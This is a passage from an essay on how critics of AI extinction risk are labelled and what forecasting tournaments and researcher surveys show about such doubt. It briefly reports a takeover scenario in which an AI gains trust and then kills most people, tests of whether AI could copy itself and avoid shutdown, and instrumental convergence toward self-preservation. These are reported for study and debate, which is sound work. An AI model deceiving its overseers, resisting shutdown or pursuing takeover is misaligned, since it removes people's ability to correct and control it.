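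### Other names and narrower claims

In April 2025, a few months after Riley placed them among the skeptics of doom, the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor named their own position "AI as normal technology", meaning that AI is comparable to electricity. A notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes them as rejecting both "utopian and dystopian visions", which they think treat AI like a separate species.

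This name describes their view, including their disagreement with the optimists, which "skeptic of AI doom" leaves out. But "normal" can sound like "unimportant", so they have to add that they don't mean to understate AI's impact. The name also contains their conclusion, so a journalist who described AI as a normal technology without attributing the phrase would be taking their side.

The psychologist Steven Pinker applies the word to his own view, but he specifies what he is skeptical about. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) recalls that he "expressed scepticism about such scenarios" in a 2018 book. His example comes from "AI 2027", a forecast Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people trust it and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

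The subtitle of Pinker's essay refers to "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". Under this distinction, someone can support work on making AI safe and still reject forecasts of extinction. Yampolskiy's definition blurs the two by counting doubts about the value of safety research as AI risk skepticism. Many safety researchers would probably object to Pinker's distinction, because they do the work to prevent extinction. The word "safety" is also disputed. Bristow and colleagues point out that using it only for extinction implies that discriminatory policing is not a safety problem for the people it affects.

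Marcus has kept the label but narrowed his claim. In his September 2026 article against the idea of extinction by 2030, he accepts that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day, but doubts that machines are trying to take over now or will try anytime soon. He also says nobody has properly explained how a superintelligent machine with a motive would kill every human. He praises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as a call to take AI risk seriously, though he finds its account of extinction weak.

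Marcus also thinks ten years of "Doomer" talk have made things worse by bringing investors' money to the leading AI companies and concentrating power in a way that is itself highly dangerous. He gives no direct evidence that investors responded to the warnings, and the companies' products are a simpler explanation for the investment. He also seems less careful about the labels he gives other people than about his own. Two years after complaining that Newton had caricatured him, he wrote that Coxon appeared to be "a card-carrying member of that party".

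### Whether the label is fair

"AI risk skeptic" is short enough for a headline, true of all four critics on the claim at issue, and milder than "denier" or "doomer". Scientists generally consider skepticism a virtue, and in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell includes being skeptical of hypotheses among six principles for testing AI. The word may be too mild for LeCun, because a skeptic usually still has some doubt and he says he isn't worried at all.

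The label defines people by what they doubt, as "atheist" does, and this objection to it matters little as long as nobody mistakes the label for a full description. But a single label also suggests a single scale, with doomers at the other end. When the Quanta interviewer mentioned doomers and optimists, Mitchell added two other divisions, over whether AI is smarter than people and over whether people love it or hate it. She called these "separate dimensions, but maybe they're correlated". The more closely they are correlated, the more a reader can infer from the label about someone's other views, though for LeCun and Bender a reader can infer very little.

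A second, less convincing objection is that the word "skeptic" implies that extinction is the default view. "UFO skeptic" doesn't suggest that alien visits are an established fact, and people normally expect whoever makes a surprising claim to provide the evidence. The objection still has some force because "climate skeptic" refers to people who doubt something that scientists have established.

More seriously, the label can make people who warn of other dangers sound unworried, as can the "AI sceptic" headline about Bender. "AI risk" ordinarily includes deepfakes, biased policing and weapons that pick the wrong target. The label may also affect how people argue. Bristow and colleagues warn that sorting people into exclusive camps makes them easier to stereotype and leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who say so when the other side is right. Marcus acted as one when he defended Coxon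 against attacks on his character. Bristow and colleagues draw on research into political conflict and the debates over climate change and COVID-19, so their warning is a reasonable guess about AI rather than a finding.

Writers can avoid much of this problem by naming the claim the person doubts. "X-risk skeptic" is more precise, but many newspaper readers won't know what x-risk is. The host of the Towards Data Science podcast did better when he introduced Mitchell as "a prominent skeptic of a lot of the AI existential risk arguments". That is too long for a headline, but it makes clear what she doubts without suggesting that she thinks AI is harmless.

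## What surveys and experiments show about people who doubt extinction risk

Researchers usually decide who counts as a skeptic by the probability a person gives for extinction or by an answer on a questionnaire, and they have used very different cutoffs.

### Eleven forecasters with low estimates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a measured record of accurate short-term predictions, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

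The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study. The organizers recruited eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. They matched the skeptics with eleven "concerned" experts, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. For eight weeks the two sides argued on a forum and in video calls, where the organizers asked them to summarize each other's views. *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025.

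The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

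Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk, a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments. Some skeptics raised their estimates and others lowered them. The skeptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it is hard to say that the group as a whole changed its view.

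The label "skeptic" covers a wide range of risk estimates. The highest and lowest estimates among skeptics differed by a factor of 20,000, while the most worried skeptic and the least worried concerned participant ended up 0.4 percentage points apart.

Both the skeptics and the concerned group expected AI to become powerful. The skeptics' median estimate was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the concerned group's was 88%. The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

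Forecasting Research Institute researchers attribute part of this disagreement to general habits of thought. The skeptics assumed the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. One of the best candidates was whether METR, a group that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the result would shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, averaged over both possible answers. But the skeptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would move them more than theory. The agent attacks of 2026 come close to what they had in mind, though nobody seems to have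 published new estimates from these eleven people.

The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes less severe than extinction, such as a halving of the population or very low well-being. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Because both the period and the outcomes changed, these answers alone can't show which change narrowed the gap. Another question kept the 2100 deadline and asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The medians were still far apart, at 1% and 32%, which suggests that the longer period explains much of the narrowing.

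Some of the skeptics were uneasy about the name the researchers had given them. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another said, "I consider that I'm risk concerned," but accepted that their forecast technically put them in the skeptical camp.

The study can't show how common such people are. The organizers picked 22 participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap partly reflects the recruitment. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, also recommended some of the concerned experts. The study's skeptics are a different group from the ones in the newspapers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%, less than a tenth of the median skeptic's. Bender, who doesn't think "AI" is one thing, might refuse to give a number.

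A good record on short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics, may also be a poor guide to accuracy on AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected 2030, but AI reached that standard in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up found that both groups had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that later occurred. This is a reason to trust the 2450 date less, but it is weaker evidence against the 0.12% figure, because the skeptics already expected very capable AI this century.

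### Two clusters of beliefs

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for skeptics among people who work on AI. He emailed 1,090 of them, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements, which he grouped using Yampolskiy's catalogue of objections.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people expected advanced AI to start trying to preserve itself and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

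These are clusters of statements. Field linked two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25, a modest threshold that leaves room for many people to agree with statements from each cluster. His totals show that such people exist. Of his respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These figures add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

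The true overlap could be anywhere from 20% to 43%. A person can consistently think that a danger is exaggerated and still want the people building the technology to work on it. On average, both the academics and the industry respondents leaned towards agreeing with both statements. A reporter who saw only one of the two answers might call these people skeptics or worried, depending on which answer it was.

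LeCun would also be hard to place, because he shares the first cluster's confidence that AI can be controlled but wants to give machines their own objectives.

The sample is too small and too self-selected for the percentages to be reliable estimates for AI researchers in general. About 10% of those invited responded, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so. Comparisons between professions are even less reliable, because every average that Field reports for safety researchers is consistent with a group of seven people, and most of the safety researchers came through the fellowship program that funded the survey.

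### Does unfamiliarity explain the doubt?

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. He also compares this skepticism to doubt about climate science, which delayed action, though he warns that undue alarm could do harm too. Supporting the comparison would require evidence that the doubters are unaware of something that would change their minds.

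His main example is instrumental convergence, the technical name for Bengio's point against LeCun that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share subgoals such as self-preservation. In the results, 21% of respondents knew the concept well or fairly well. The abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of it. A table shows that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the other 37% knew at least a little about it.

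Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. It is also unclear whether knowing the idea changed their views, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

Field's own experiment counts against his explanation. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and the fourth an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions hardly moved, and he found no clear difference between the texts. A short text is a weak test, but the organizers of the 2023 study gave skeptical forecasters a reading list on existential risk, and the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and still ended with a forecast of 0.12%. These forecasters had been doubtful enough to qualify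 for the skeptic group, so people with less settled views might have reacted differently.

A much larger survey of AI researchers had a similar result. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or a similar outcome, the same as the median for all respondents. Ignorance may explain some people's doubts, but it doesn't seem to distinguish skeptics from everyone else.

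### Where to draw the line

AI Impacts also ran the survey of 1,580 researchers that Alexander cited in defense of AI safety, collecting the answers in 2024. In October 2025 the group still described the results as "coming soon", and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used the 2023 survey as its human benchmark. The 2023 survey is therefore the better source on the spread of opinion.

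*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes their most direct question, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered that version, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large numbers.

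Someone who gave the median estimate of 5% would belong to neither group in the forecasting study, which recruited skeptics with estimates below 1% and concerned participants with estimates above 10%. That is over forty times the median skeptic's final estimate and a quarter of the concerned group's.

The wording of the question also affects the result. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on which version they saw. If a skeptic is anyone who gives less than 10%, the wording alone would determine whether about one researcher in eight counts as a skeptic.

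A survey at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. She calls this a corrective to media hype. The result shows that extinction is rarely a researcher's first worry, but not that researchers think the chance is tiny. A person who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

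| Possible test for a "skeptic" | Survey | Share who would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't name existential risk as the top worry | Karanam | About 97% |
| Gives extinction or similar less than a 10% chance | Grace and colleagues | 49% to 62% |
| Agrees that catastrophic risks are overstated | Field | 43% |
| Doesn't agree that technical researchers should be concerned | Field | 23% |

The samples differ, so the gaps between rows in the table aren't due only to the questions. But the last two rows come from the same survey.

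Critics say that doubters may avoid AI Impacts' survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because of how it framed its questions. AI Impacts replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. This is a good answer to the charge that doubters quit halfway, but a less complete one about people who never started, since only 15% of those invited took part. That was still higher than the UCL survey's response rate of 4%.

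Self-selection can affect the answers. When researchers asked the audience at a Harvard event on extinction risk a slightly altered version of the extinction question, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. Opinion may also have shifted since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. But that question was about policy, and some of those researchers may think extinction is unlikely.

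### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They tested the critics' claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harms AI is already causing. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

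The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms. People in every group rated those harms as more likely than existential ones.

One result fit the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger third experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance, so the earlier result was probably a fluke, or at least too unstable to rely on.

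These experiments are good evidence on whether a few alarming headlines make the public care less about bias or lost jobs, but they can't show what years of such coverage would do. Participants could also give every danger a high score, so they didn't have to choose between them. Lawmakers have limited time and funders have limited money, so extinction could crowd out other subjects among them even if public concern stayed the same. The House of Lords was referring to this problem when, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers.

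Hoes said cautiously in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates the case in concluding that the claim that such discussion distracts from present problems "simply is not true".

Hoes and Gilardi also found that ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two factors in their statistical analysis, which suggests that the public treats them as different subjects.

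Nobody seems to have tested whether the word "skeptic" makes readers trust a critic more or less. The closest experiments vary the message instead of the label. For example, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and concluded that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern about AI more than messages about extinction do. To test the label, researchers would have to show people the same article with the critic introduced as a "skeptic" in one version and only as a computer scientist in another.
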